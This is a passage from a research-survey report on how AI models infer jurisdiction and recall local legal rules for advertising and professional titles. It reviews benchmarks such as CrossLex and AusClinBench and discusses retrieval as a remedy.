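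A language or currency counts under this test only if it differs from the one generally used where the trader is based. Even that is debatable, since both factors are irrelevant under a recital to the EU regulation on the law governing contracts, as SCL's *Web Sites and Jurisdiction* points out. The test is about where people can sue, so it does not settle which labelling rules apply. It is still a sensible checklist for a model because it involves weighing several signals together.

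The language of a request is a poor signal of jurisdiction on its own. Sellers all over the world write in English, and German is an official language in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. People also ask questions in the language they find easiest. A software developer in Toronto who asks in Chinese whether "software engineer" is allowed on a business card needs Ontario's rule.

### One supplement page for Germany and Texas

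Suppose a company in Berlin wants an English web page that says "Our probiotic supports immunity", with prices in euros and dollars. The language suggests Britain or the United States, the company's location suggests Germany, and the currencies suggest both the eurozone and the United States. Only the list of places the company ships to shows which rules apply. This company will ship to buyers in Germany and Texas, so the rules for both places apply.

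For German buyers, the sentence breaks the EU's rules on health claims because neither "probiotic" nor "supports immunity" is backed by an approved claim. If the product contained enough vitamin C, the page could use the approved claim about that vitamin and the immune system instead.

For buyers in Texas, US federal law allows the original sentence if the company meets the usual conditions for supplement claims. Texas's law against deceptive advertising also applies.

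A competitor or a consumer group might also sue over the page. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007) determines which country's law applies to such civil cases in most member states. For unfair competition, courts apply the law of the country where the advertising affects competition or consumers' collective interests. That law can come from outside the EU, so a German court could have to apply Texan law to the Texan sales. The regulation does not cover administrative matters, so it does not determine which labelling statute a food authority enforces.

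Where the seller is based still matters somewhat. In principle, EU food law covers exported food unless the importing country's rules or authorities provide otherwise. The Berlin company should check whether that exception applies before it relies on American rules for the jars it sends to Texas.

A model that assumed American law applied because the text was in English would write a page that breaks the rules for the German buyers. If it went by the company's address instead, it would probably remove a sentence the company could legally use in Texas.

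### What models assume when nobody names a place

A model's *jurisdictional default* is the country or state whose rules it applies when the user names none. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured how this default changes with the language of the question. They wrote 60 short phrases about taxes, employment, public services and similar subjects, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that pointed to a country. A bilingual researcher produced matching English and Chinese versions.

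Seven models received both versions. Four were American (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered under three conditions: with no added system prompt, with a system prompt containing instructions to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and with one containing an instruction to give only a single best answer.

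This produced 2,520 responses. One bilingual annotator labelled each response with the country whose rules it mainly used, without seeing which model had written it. A second person labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 125. The combined results for all seven models were as follows.

| System prompt | English input: US rules assumed | Chinese input: Chinese rules assumed |
|---|---|---|
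| None added | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| One answer only | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Asking for a single answer tripled the share of English responses that assumed American rules. Without that instruction, most English responses compared several countries or stayed general, which is reasonable when the user hasn't said where they are. The instruction made little difference in Chinese, where about half of the responses assumed Chinese rules even without it. Chinese speakers abroad therefore risk getting the wrong country's rules in ordinary use. For English speakers, the risk is greatest on services whose operators have told the model to be brief and decisive.

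All seven models tended to assume Chinese rules when prompted in Chinese and American rules when prompted in English, so the developer's nationality does not explain the pattern. When they had to give one answer to an English prompt, the Chinese models assumed American rules in 81.1 per cent of responses, compared with 69.6 per cent for the American models, which more often chose a third country's rules.

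Wang and Suresh suggest that English text about taxes or trade unions mostly discusses American institutions, so models learn to connect the two, but their audit could not test this explanation. The translations may differ subtly, and companies may add hidden instructions to the models they serve. The prompts were also bare phrases with no follow-up, and none was about using a protected title or making a health claim. The same lean toward the United States probably affects restricted terms, but the percentages may be quite different.

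Tests on ordinary questions have produced lower figures. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, took real English queries that people had put to chatbots and gave them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The answers fell back on American laws, institutions or norms without any cue in 9.1 per cent of cases, and in 13.1 per cent when the models could search the web. (A search that names no country may simply return American pages.)

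These rates understate the risk for legal questions, because many of the queries, such as one about foods high in protein, have nearly the same answer everywhere. Ceron and colleagues also used a model to judge the answers. Its recall against human labels was only 0.75 across their fairness and safety criteria, so it may have missed some failures.

### When the user names the city

When the user names a place, the model doesn't have to guess the jurisdiction, but the quality of its answer still depends on which place it is. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from an online legal advice forum, covering housing, employment, family law, and crime and traffic. They rewrote the problems to remove local details, then set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

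Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to answer each question, cite a law down to the exact provision and summarise it. The researchers asked every question ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two lawyers then compared the 900 resulting responses with the laws they cited.

The lawyers found errors in 45 per cent of the responses for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing the right rule but the wrong subsection. The share of responses with major errors was 24 per cent for Los Angeles, 37 per cent for London and 46 per cent for Sydney.

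The results for Sydney also show why naming a city may not be enough. Employment there falls mainly under federal law, while the state of New South Wales regulates renting. Errors appeared in 39 per cent of responses that cited the federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act. A model that correctly places the user in Australia may still have to find the right state, and it may be much less accurate on that state's law than on federal law. This matters for restricted terms because states and provinces often regulate professional titles, as Ontario and Alberta do with "engineer".

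Curran and colleagues suspect that the training data contained less about smaller jurisdictions, though they could not inspect it. Another possible explanation is that the forum's users are mostly American, so their problems may fit Californian law better even after rewriting. The right law may also have been easier to find in California, which collects much of its law in a few large codes. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London. These models are now two years old and newer ones probably make fewer errors, but the study gives no reason to think the gap between places has closed.

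Asking a model the same question several times can help reveal doubtful answers. The lawyers found fewer errors when the ten responses matched word for word more often (correlation −0.89). A company that drafts text for many jurisdictions could have a person review a draft when the model's repeated answers disagree.

### CrossLex: the same facts in three legal systems

The Berlin company needs a model to put the correct rule for each market on the right version of the page. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this ability with the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

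The researchers chose 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. They wrote seven sets of facts for each issue, without naming a country, and turned the 385 sets into 6,149 questions of three kinds:

- *Single-jurisdiction questions* name one legal system and ask for the right conclusion under it.
- *Joint questions* offer several options, each giving a conclusion for all three systems, and ask which option is right throughout.
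- *Matching questions* provide a pool of conclusions and ask the model to assign them to China, California and Germany.

The model must also cite the laws that support its answer. Its citation score, called F1, combines precision (the share of its citations that are correct) with recall (the share of the required citations that it gave). The benchmark's main measure, Grounded Joint (GJ), gives credit for citations only when the answer is right:

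GJ = (1/N) × Σ (cₙ × F1ₙ)

N is the number of questions, cₙ is 1 if answer n is right and 0 if it is wrong, and F1ₙ is the citation score for that answer.

Suppose a model answers three questions. Its first answer is right but cites only one of the two required laws. The citations have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the answer's F1 score is (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The second answer is right and cites exactly the required laws, so it scores 1. The third cites the right laws but reaches the wrong conclusion, so it scores 0. The average is (0.67 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 56 per cent, although the model answered two thirds of the questions correctly.

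The table gives accuracy on each kind of question, then the Grounded Joint score for matching.

| Model | Single | Joint | Matching | Matching, GJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 34.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
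| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.6 answered almost every single-jurisdiction question correctly but got fewer than half of the matching questions right. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell much less. Citations were weak even on the easiest task, where GPT-5.6 had a Grounded Joint score of 59.8 per cent.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn the rules and still apply them to the wrong country. The benchmark names all three jurisdictions, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer the jurisdiction from a currency or an address.

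### How reliable the CrossLex scores are

Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and their citations were consistent with the approved sources. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. The filter removed questions that were difficult for these models or that they answered differently, so it probably inflates the scores on the two easier tasks. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are successors to two of the models used in the filter, and their near-perfect results do not mean that they can correctly answer almost any question about the law of the three jurisdictions.

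Joint questions are also easier than they look, because a model can use German law alone to rule out every option with the wrong German conclusion. Fifteen of the seventeen models tested did better on joint questions than on single-jurisdiction ones. The smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 46.2 per cent on single-jurisdiction questions and 70.7 per cent on joint ones.

An answer counts as correct only if the assignments for all three places are right, which could make the matching results look worse than they are. This rule explains part of Llama's low score. Llama was right about California 77.8 per cent of the time, Germany 66.0 per cent and China 42.4 per cent, but about all three together only 27.6 per cent. The rule had less effect on GPT-5.6, which usually got all three places wrong when it failed. Its scores for the individual places were between 46.6 and 50.7 per cent, close to its combined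 score of 43.7 per cent.

The pattern is odd because the filter covered the matching questions too. GPT-5.5 had given the same answer as two other models to each of these questions, yet its successor got most of them wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did badly on questions that earlier models from the same companies had helped to select. A difference between the filter and the final test in the instructions, answer format or scoring seems more likely than a loss of legal knowledge between versions.

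Claude's result suggests that a current model can do the task. GPT-5.6's headline figure makes the evidence that it confuses countries look stronger than it is. A company that wants to use either model for several markets should test it with the company's own prompts and output format.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning on CrossLex

Yang and colleagues also tried giving models the text of the law. Their retrieval system first identified the target jurisdiction, then searched its laws with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by how well their words match the query. The retrieved text helped models choose the right answer in some settings, but it improved Grounded Joint only modestly. A model with the right German and Californian provisions in its prompt still has to connect each one to the right conclusion.

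Fine-tuning smaller models on part of CrossLex helped more. The researchers used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Citations and Grounded Joint scores improved substantially, and accuracy stayed high. Some of the small models approached or outperformed much larger commercial ones, particularly on citations.

The fine-tuned models may have learned only which law to cite for each of the 165 combinations of issue and jurisdiction. Yang and colleagues kept all the questions about one set of facts together in either the training or the test data, but they did not do the same for legal issues, so the same 55 issues probably appear in both with different facts. Fine-tuning might not help a model with a new issue or with the law of another jurisdiction, such as Texas.

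### Asking, stating the scope, or writing for everywhere

When it is unclear which jurisdiction's rules apply, or when several sets of rules do, a model has three reasonable options. It can prompt the user to specify a jurisdiction, write for one jurisdiction and name it, or use only wording that is lawful everywhere the text might reach.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* illustrates the first policy.

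In this 2026 paper, a tenant tells a model the landlord will not repair the heating. The paper rejects both stating one universal deadline and refusing to discuss housing law. In the preferred reply, the model offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair and asks for the tenant's location and the date of notice before giving a deadline.

Asking the user adds a turn to the conversation and takes some effort. Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions may burden newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. Asking also fails when nobody is there to reply, such as when a shop generates thousands of product descriptions overnight. The wording of the question matters too. If a model asks the Berlin company where it is based instead of where it will sell the product, the company will answer "Berlin" and the model won't learn about Texas.

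Models often don't ask for the facts they need to give sound legal advice. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four lawyers reviewed chatbot conversations about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury, and found this problem in all three fields.

The same researchers compared 23 chatbots with and without the user's location. When given the location, 21 chatbots gave legal advice more often, and the median increase across all 23 was 4.4 percentage points. Users who tell a model where they are may therefore get more specific advice, which helps only if the model gets the local rule right.

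The second policy gives the user an answer immediately. Escher and colleagues quote a GPT-5.5 reply that began "Assuming you're in California", written to a person who had shouted a resignation at a manager and walked out. A user in Ohio who notices those words can tell that the answer may not apply, but has to ask again. When the model is drafting copy, the user may also paste the paragraph into a web page without the stated assumption. For the Berlin company, the model could write one version labelled for Germany and another for Texas, but the company would then have to maintain both and show each buyer the right one.

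Using only wording that is lawful everywhere lets the company run one page instead of two, but it gives up claims that are lawful in some of the markets. The Berlin page would drop "probiotic" and "supports immunity" even for readers in Texas, where competitors could keep using them. This deliberate over-restriction also requires the model to have accurate information about the rules of every market, including small ones where its information may be poor.

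Following the stricter country's rules may not be enough either. If the shared page used the EU's approved claim about vitamin C, American law would still require the disclaimer and the notice to the FDA. Sometimes no single wording satisfies both countries' rules. A clinical associate working in both England and Scotland may need two staff profiles because the recognised titles differ.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask which jurisdiction applies or state the scope of its answer, but they have not tested either policy with users. For the Berlin company's website, it is probably best to ask where the company sells and then write two versions. Shared wording makes more sense for a printed label that has to go on every jar, because the company cannot change it for each buyer.

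## What models recall of local rules without help

A model that has identified a job advertisement as being for an office in Calgary still needs Alberta's rule. If the prompt doesn't include it, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Rules that few places share are a particular problem, because the training text usually contains more about the common rule that contradicts them.

### Why a rare rule is hard to learn from text

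A toy calculation illustrates the problem. All its numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical country with 50 states, 45 let anyone use the title "counsellor" and five reserve it for licence holders. If a model's training text contains 100 documents about each state's rule, 4,500 documents describe the title as open and 500 describe it as reserved.

Someone then asks about one of the five strict states. A model that ignored the state's name and followed the balance of the documents would give the right answer only 10 per cent of the time. A better model gives extra weight to documents about the state in question. If each of those counts *w* times as much as a document about another state, the share of the evidence that supports the right answer is:

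(100w + 400) / (100w + 4,900)

With a weight of 20, the share is 2,400 / 6,900, or about 35 per cent. The weight has to exceed 41 before the evidence for the strict state's rule outweighs the evidence for the common one. For a question about one of the 45 open states, 93 per cent of the evidence supports the correct rule at a weight of 20, and the model can answer correctly even without any information about that state.

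The number of states that follow a rule is only a rough guide to how much text describes it. California's ban on most noncompete agreements, contracts that stop departing employees from working for a rival, is a minority rule in the United States, but lawyers and journalists have written about it at length, so a model may know it well. A small state's exemption for school counsellors is unlikely to get as much coverage.

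A similar imbalance arises when a legislature amends a rule, because almost all existing text about the rule describes the old version.

*Interference* occurs when a familiar rule that contradicts the correct one affects a model's answer. It can keep the model from recalling a local rule, and it may also make the model misapply a rule that is in the prompt.

### Rules that most states, few states or no states follow

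Colin Doyle, of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Aaron Tucker, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, looked for interference in American law. They presented their paper, *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

They chose damages (the money a court awards), hearsay (the use of out-of-court statements as evidence) and noncompete agreements, three areas in which states disagree. In each area they compared a rule that most states follow, a rule that few follow, and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. They also wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts per area, designed so that the outcome depended on the rule.

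The prompt told each model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then gave it the facts and one of the three rules. The models therefore didn't need to recall the law, and they couldn't have recalled the hypothetical rules, since no state has them.

Doyle and Tucker found that the models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones. If the models had simply applied the rule in front of them, they should have done equally well on all three.

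Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this order. Models handled the hypothetical rules better than minority rules, even though minority rules appear in legal texts and the hypothetical ones should have been the least familiar. Doyle and Tucker suggest that more common rules interfere with the uncommon ones that contradict them. If so, this interference can persist even when the prompt states the correct rule.

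A hypothetical rule also contradicts the majority rule, so it is less clear why it would be less affected. Textbooks and judgments often discuss a minority rule alongside the majority one, so stating the minority rule in a prompt may make the model more likely to apply the majority rule. An invented rule has no such association. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The rules may also have differed in difficulty, since a real minority rule can have complications that a researcher would leave out of an invented one. With at most 12 sets of facts per area, a few awkward cases could affect the ranking. The paper's abstract reports the ranking without accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how often interference would cause errors in a real draft.

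*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, by Co and Konuganti, found a comparable pattern in a chess variant where a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. The experiment used 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. From the same positions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under standard ones. The models may have carried over patterns from ordinary chess, or they may have learned less about the variant. Doyle and Tucker's hypothetical rules help separate these explanations in law, but the chess experiment has no equivalent.

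### An Australian test with and without the rule

Doyle and Tucker supplied the rule, but *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested what models recall unaided, using 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow. Daniel Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne who also works at Monash University, put the questions to 28 models between July and October 2026.

Each model answered every question twice. The first version, which Epstein calls blind, contained a short scenario and the question. The second added the exact text of the governing clause from which he had written the answer. In both versions, a system prompt told the model to answer under Australian rules and not according to practice in another country, but the prompt gave no date.

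Models could fill in a fixed form or decline to answer. An answer counted as correct only if every field matched the key. The table shows how often the 28 models were right without the clause.

| Subject | Questions | Right without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for subsidised medicines | 24 | 56.0% |
| Medicare billing | 52 | 64.8% |
| Professional obligations under Ahpra | 13 | 77.7% |
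| Urgent symptoms and first aid | 20 | 79.3% |
| Immunisation and screening | 33 | 87.6% |

The questions on professional obligations are the closest to the law on restricted terms. They cover the rules on advertising health services, but also other duties, such as those on prescribing.

Models ranged from 51.5 to 92.7 per cent. The table below shows the highest, the lowest and several in between. A confident error is a wrong answer given when the model could have declined to answer.

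| Model | Right without the clause | Confident errors | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.1% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2% | 22.1% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5% | 47.8% | 0.7% |

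Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, isn't statistically distinguishable from GPT-6 Astra Pro, and Epstein accessed Claude through a different service with less control over the settings. The gap between GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra Pro is too large to dismiss for these reasons, and it suggests that newer models can recall local rules much better.

### Recall failures and application failures

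Asking each question twice, first without the rule and then with it in the prompt, separates two kinds of error. A *recall failure* is an answer that is wrong without the rule but right with it. An *application failure*, which Epstein calls a reasoning failure, is an answer that is wrong even with the rule. A developer can fix recall failures by supplying the right text, but application failures need a better model, clearer instructions or a person to check the answer.

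Epstein compared 3,398 pairs of answers, each from one model answering the same question with and without the clause. He excluded cases where the model declined to answer when the clause was absent. He also excluded ten questions where a clause could supply the answer only by stating it, and five on which the official guideline takes no position.

| Without the clause | With the clause | Pairs | Share |
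|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,607 | 76.7% |
| Wrong | Right (recall failure) | 684 | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong (application failure) | 81 | 2.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 26 | 0.8% |

Of the 791 pairs with at least one wrong answer, 86 per cent were recall failures (Epstein's statistical interval is 78 to 94 per cent). Every model got at least 90 per cent of these questions right when the prompt included the clause.

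Some of the 81 application failures may be scoring errors. In an earlier release, models lost marks for correct answers worded differently from the answer key, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". Epstein converted two questions to multiple choice, then nine more. When he converted the nine, application failures fell from 168 to 77 among the 25 models tested by then. The new format may also have made those questions easier, so it's unclear how many of the original errors were only a matter of wording.

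Models still struggled with one of the converted questions, whose clause sets a rule "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Only 15 of the 28 models answered correctly with the clause, up from 11 without it. The 13 that failed with the clause all chose the option that no exception applies, although the clause stated the exception. This kind of mistake matters for restricted terms because a model that misses the exceptions in Ontario's engineering rules will tell a sound engineer to change a lawful job title.

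### A question about patient testimonials

Epstein has published one question about health advertising in full. A medical practice plans a web page headed "What our patients say", with three Google reviews praising a named doctor's care. The reviews are genuine, and nobody asked or paid for them. The model has to decide whether Australia's National Law permits the advertisement and give the maximum penalty for an individual.

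The law bans testimonials in advertisements for regulated health services, with a maximum fine of A$60,000 for an individual. Without the clause, 12 of the 28 models got both the ban and the maximum fine right, compared with all 28 when the clause was provided.

Some of the 16 models that failed may have known about the ban, because a model also failed if it gave the wrong fine or declined to answer. The maximum fine for an individual used to be A$5,000, so an answer based on the older law would have failed too. For a model drafting the practice's website, knowing about the ban matters much more than knowing the fine.

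The ban covers a kind of statement, so "Dr Lee listened to me and sorted out my back" breaks it without using a protected title. A model can learn from plenty of contrary examples written under other countries' rules. American advertising law generally allows honest testimonials from patients, so many clinics post reviews on their websites as ordinary marketing.

### Outdated rules and other countries' rules

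Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal whether the model remembered another rule or made something up. Epstein looked into this for the ten models he tested in July, which gave 571 wrong answers without the clause. By checking them against official sources, he could classify 153:

- 66 per cent gave an Australian rule that was out of date.
- 22 per cent gave another country's rule.
- 12 per cent gave a value that matched no rule he could find.

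The remaining 418 answers did not clearly fit any of these groups, so the percentages may not hold for all the errors. Still, roughly 34 answers gave a foreign rule even though the system prompt named Australia and warned against using other countries' practice. Yang and colleagues anticipated this kind of mistake in CrossLex, where some wrong options swap the rules of two jurisdictions.

On two questions about the health of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, models gave outdated or foreign guidance when the prompt did not include the relevant text. The first asked about a vaccine recommendation for adults that had recently changed. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule. The second asked for an antibiotic dose for children with a middle ear infection, and eight models gave the dose from another country's guidance. With the relevant text in the prompt,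 all 28 answered the vaccine question correctly and 27 answered the antibiotic question correctly.

Models can also apply a country's general rule where a special one exists. Four questions each required the rule for an Indigenous patient and the rule for a non-Indigenous patient. Across 112 answers, models got the Indigenous patient's rule wrong 13 times and the other patient's rule wrong 6 times. In 6 of the 13 errors, they used the value for the general population. These counts are too small to establish a difference between the two groups, and the models did no worse overall on the 20 questions about Indigenous health.

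The toy calculation would predict these errors. The old rule, the foreign rule and the general rule probably all appear in more text than the correct one. But Epstein did not measure how often each rule appears in the training data, so his results can't confirm that frequency is the cause.

### Wrong answers without a warning

When a model declines to answer a question about a rule, the user can look the rule up. Most of the models rarely declined, even when their recall was poor. Llama 4 Maverick declined 0.7 per cent of the questions and gave a confident wrong answer to 47.8 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 got only slightly more right, but it declined a fifth of the questions and made about half as many confident errors. Haiku would be the safer of the two for a service that can pass difficult questions to a person, although it was tested under different conditions, which may account for some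 of the declines.

Models also often stated a rule where none existed. The guideline takes no position on five of the immunisation questions, and the correct response was to say so. Models instead gave a definite instruction in 115 of 140 answers to these questions.

Users may also talk a model out of a correct answer. In a small side test in July, Epstein challenged correct answers with a single line. Most models kept their answers, but one changed its answer on 20 per cent of the challenged questions. The test used scripts outside the main benchmark, so other researchers can't reproduce it from the benchmark's code. In advertising, a practice manager might challenge a correct answer by saying that every other clinic in town publishes its reviews.

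### Web search instead of the clause

The ten July models also answered the questions with live web search and no clause. All ten improved, scoring between 84 and 95 per cent. Search didn't make models do worse on the questions Epstein had written so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign, though Epstein had predicted it would.

This test is more realistic than one that supplies the exact clause, because the models had to find the rule themselves. The result is also encouraging for someone asking about a well-documented national rule. Australian government bodies publish most of the benchmark's rules online, and the system prompt told the models which country's rules to look for. A provincial regulator's unwritten tolerance of a word such as "probiotic" would be harder to find.

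Epstein ran the search test under an earlier version of the scoring, so its percentages can't be compared directly with those in the tables above. He also didn't repeat it on the newer models, some of which already do about as well from memory as the tested models did with search.

### How far the Australian results reach

Epstein wrote all the answer keys, and nobody has yet reviewed them independently. He has already found one that was out of date. The question asked how long a teenager should take preventive treatment after rheumatic fever, and he had relied on a 2017 article, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen models gave the current figure and lost the mark until he corrected the key. Agreement between models isn't a reliable check either, since eight of nine models gave the same wrong answer to one billing question.

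The 13 questions on professional obligations are too few to show how well models know that area of law. Each question changes a model's score by almost eight percentage points. Epstein also chose rules that are precise, easy to check and easy to get wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often a model would be wrong in ordinary work.

The clause sometimes gives the answer away, as it does with the A$60,000 fine. On 37 questions, it states a value from the answer key that the question itself doesn't contain. Recall failures made up 92 per cent of failed pairs on those questions and 81 per cent on the others, so easy clauses explain only part of the result. (This count leaves out yes-or-no answers, which a clause can also make obvious.)

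When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 2.8 per cent of its results changed. The application failures (2.4 per cent of pairs) and the answers that became wrong when he added the clause (0.8 per cent) could therefore be largely noise. Recall failures, at 20.1 per cent, are far too common to be explained that way.

The benchmark doesn't compare Australian states, but American results suggest that local differences can be large. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models on state labour law with retrieval. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. The benefit of retrieval over unaided answers also varied by state. Arkansas has far fewer people than Virginia, so a state's population doesn't reliably predict how well a model will handle its law.

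### Why supplying the rule helped more in one study

Doyle and Tucker's models did worse on uncommon rules, even though they were given the rule, while Epstein's answered about 97 per cent of the paired questions correctly once they had the clause. These findings are compatible, partly because Epstein compared answers with and without the rule, whereas Doyle and Tucker always supplied it and compared common rules with uncommon ones. A model that scored 98 per cent on majority rules, 95 per cent on hypothetical rules and 92 per cent on minority rules (invented figures) would reproduce Doyle and Tucker's ranking and still apply the rule correctly nearly every time.

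The tasks also differed. Many of Epstein's questions call for a number, an interval or a yes or no, and the clause often nearly states the answer. The exam questions on damages and hearsay require a model to apply a rule to a set of facts, which gives it more chances to revert to the usual analysis.

Epstein didn't sort his questions by how unusual the Australian rule is, so his totals don't show whether interference caused some of the 107 errors that models made with the clause in the prompt. His results show that missing knowledge is the larger problem on his questions, but they don't rule out interference on the hardest ones.

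If an employer in Calgary wants to advertise for a "software engineer", putting Alberta's exemption in the prompt will probably be enough, because it leaves little for the model to work out. A staff biography that adds "signs off the safety of control systems" is harder, because the model would have to decide whether those words claim more than the exemption allows. The model has probably also learned from stricter guidance, such as Ontario's, which is more likely to interfere with its answer in this second case. Having the right statute in the prompt may not prevent this.

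## Retrieving the rule: what it fixes and where it fails

Epstein's models answered almost every question correctly once the prompt contained the governing clause, but Epstein had picked out the clause. A model that writes an advertisement has to detect on its own that a clause may apply, and then find it.

### Five steps from a request to a lawful advertisement

Suppose the owner of a small drinks company asks a model for "a cheerful 40-word ad for our kombucha, for cafés in Munich". The first draft calls the drink "bursting with probiotics". To get that word right by retrieval, the model and the software around it have to complete five steps:

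1. Notice that "probiotics" may be restricted.
2. Form a query, such as "probiotic health claim food advertising EU".
3. Fetch the current text for the right place, which is EU Regulation 1924/2006 and not the American law on supplements.
4. Gather the definitions and exceptions. These include the regulation's definition of a health claim, the 2007 guidance that treats "contains probiotics" as one, and the approved claim about live yoghurt cultures.
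5. Apply them to the sentence. Kombucha isn't yoghurt, so the approved claim doesn't help and the word has to go.

If each step works 95 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all five steps work about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). An advertisement with three restricted words would then be entirely correct less than half the time (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). To get a single word right 95 per cent of the time, each step has to work almost 99 per cent of the time.

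Failures at different steps are probably not independent, because an obscure rule is hard to notice, find and apply. The overall success rate would be 75 per cent if the failures never fell on the same words and 95 per cent if they always did, so assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of the range.

The steps are also unlikely to be equally reliable. If a model notices only half of the restricted words and the other four steps each still work 95 per cent of the time, it handles about 41 per cent of the words correctly. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that only to 50 per cent.

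### Requests for copy don't ask about the law

The kombucha request specifies a tone, a length and a place. It asks no legal question, so the model has to raise one unprompted.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) measured how often models recognise a problem that the request doesn't mention. Maloo gave 16 models 223 workplace tasks that included the facts they needed but no hint about which facts mattered. In one task, models drafted a performance plan around an employee's listed shortcomings without noticing that the employee was a protected whistleblower.

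A model failed a task if it missed any of the core points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9 per cent of tasks. The models could explain the relevant concepts when asked directly. Their failed answers still met about half of the other criteria, so a busy manager could easily mistake them for good work.

Maloo chose tasks whose obvious reading is wrong, and most depend on strategy, such as a possible bluff in a salary negotiation. Newer models may also do better. The rate for restricted words could be much higher, at least for notorious ones such as "guaranteed return".

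Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, obtained better results on unstated legal risks. They tested 24 models, without tools, on 4,435 questions about privacy, discrimination and other matters that Chinese and EU rules on AI cover. Scores ranged from 16 to 79 out of 100. Three legal experts averaged 73 on a small sample of the questions; GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 scored higher.

An answer earned up to 60 points for including the required content and up to 40 for leaving out prohibited content, so an answer that mentioned no risks could still score 40. These scores are therefore not detection rates, but the gap between models is large enough to matter to a company that wants to save money by drafting its advertisements with a small model.

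A model with a search tool may also fail to use it. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 questions about news published after their training and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 per cent of the news questions, but Mistral Small did so on only 20 per cent.

More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, rewarding them for searching and then answering correctly and penalizing most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. The models tested were small and older, and the search records for two of the five were unreliable. Still, a request for a kombucha advertisement contains no such cue, and a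 model can write the advertisement fluently from memory.

A developer can make the legal search automatic, without relying on the model to request it. For example, a service that writes advertisements can run the search on every draft.

### Searching with the words of the draft

The search has to come after the first draft, because the word "probiotics" doesn't appear until then. A search on words from the owner's request ("cheerful", "kombucha", "cafés" and "Munich") is likely to return recipes and competitors' websites.

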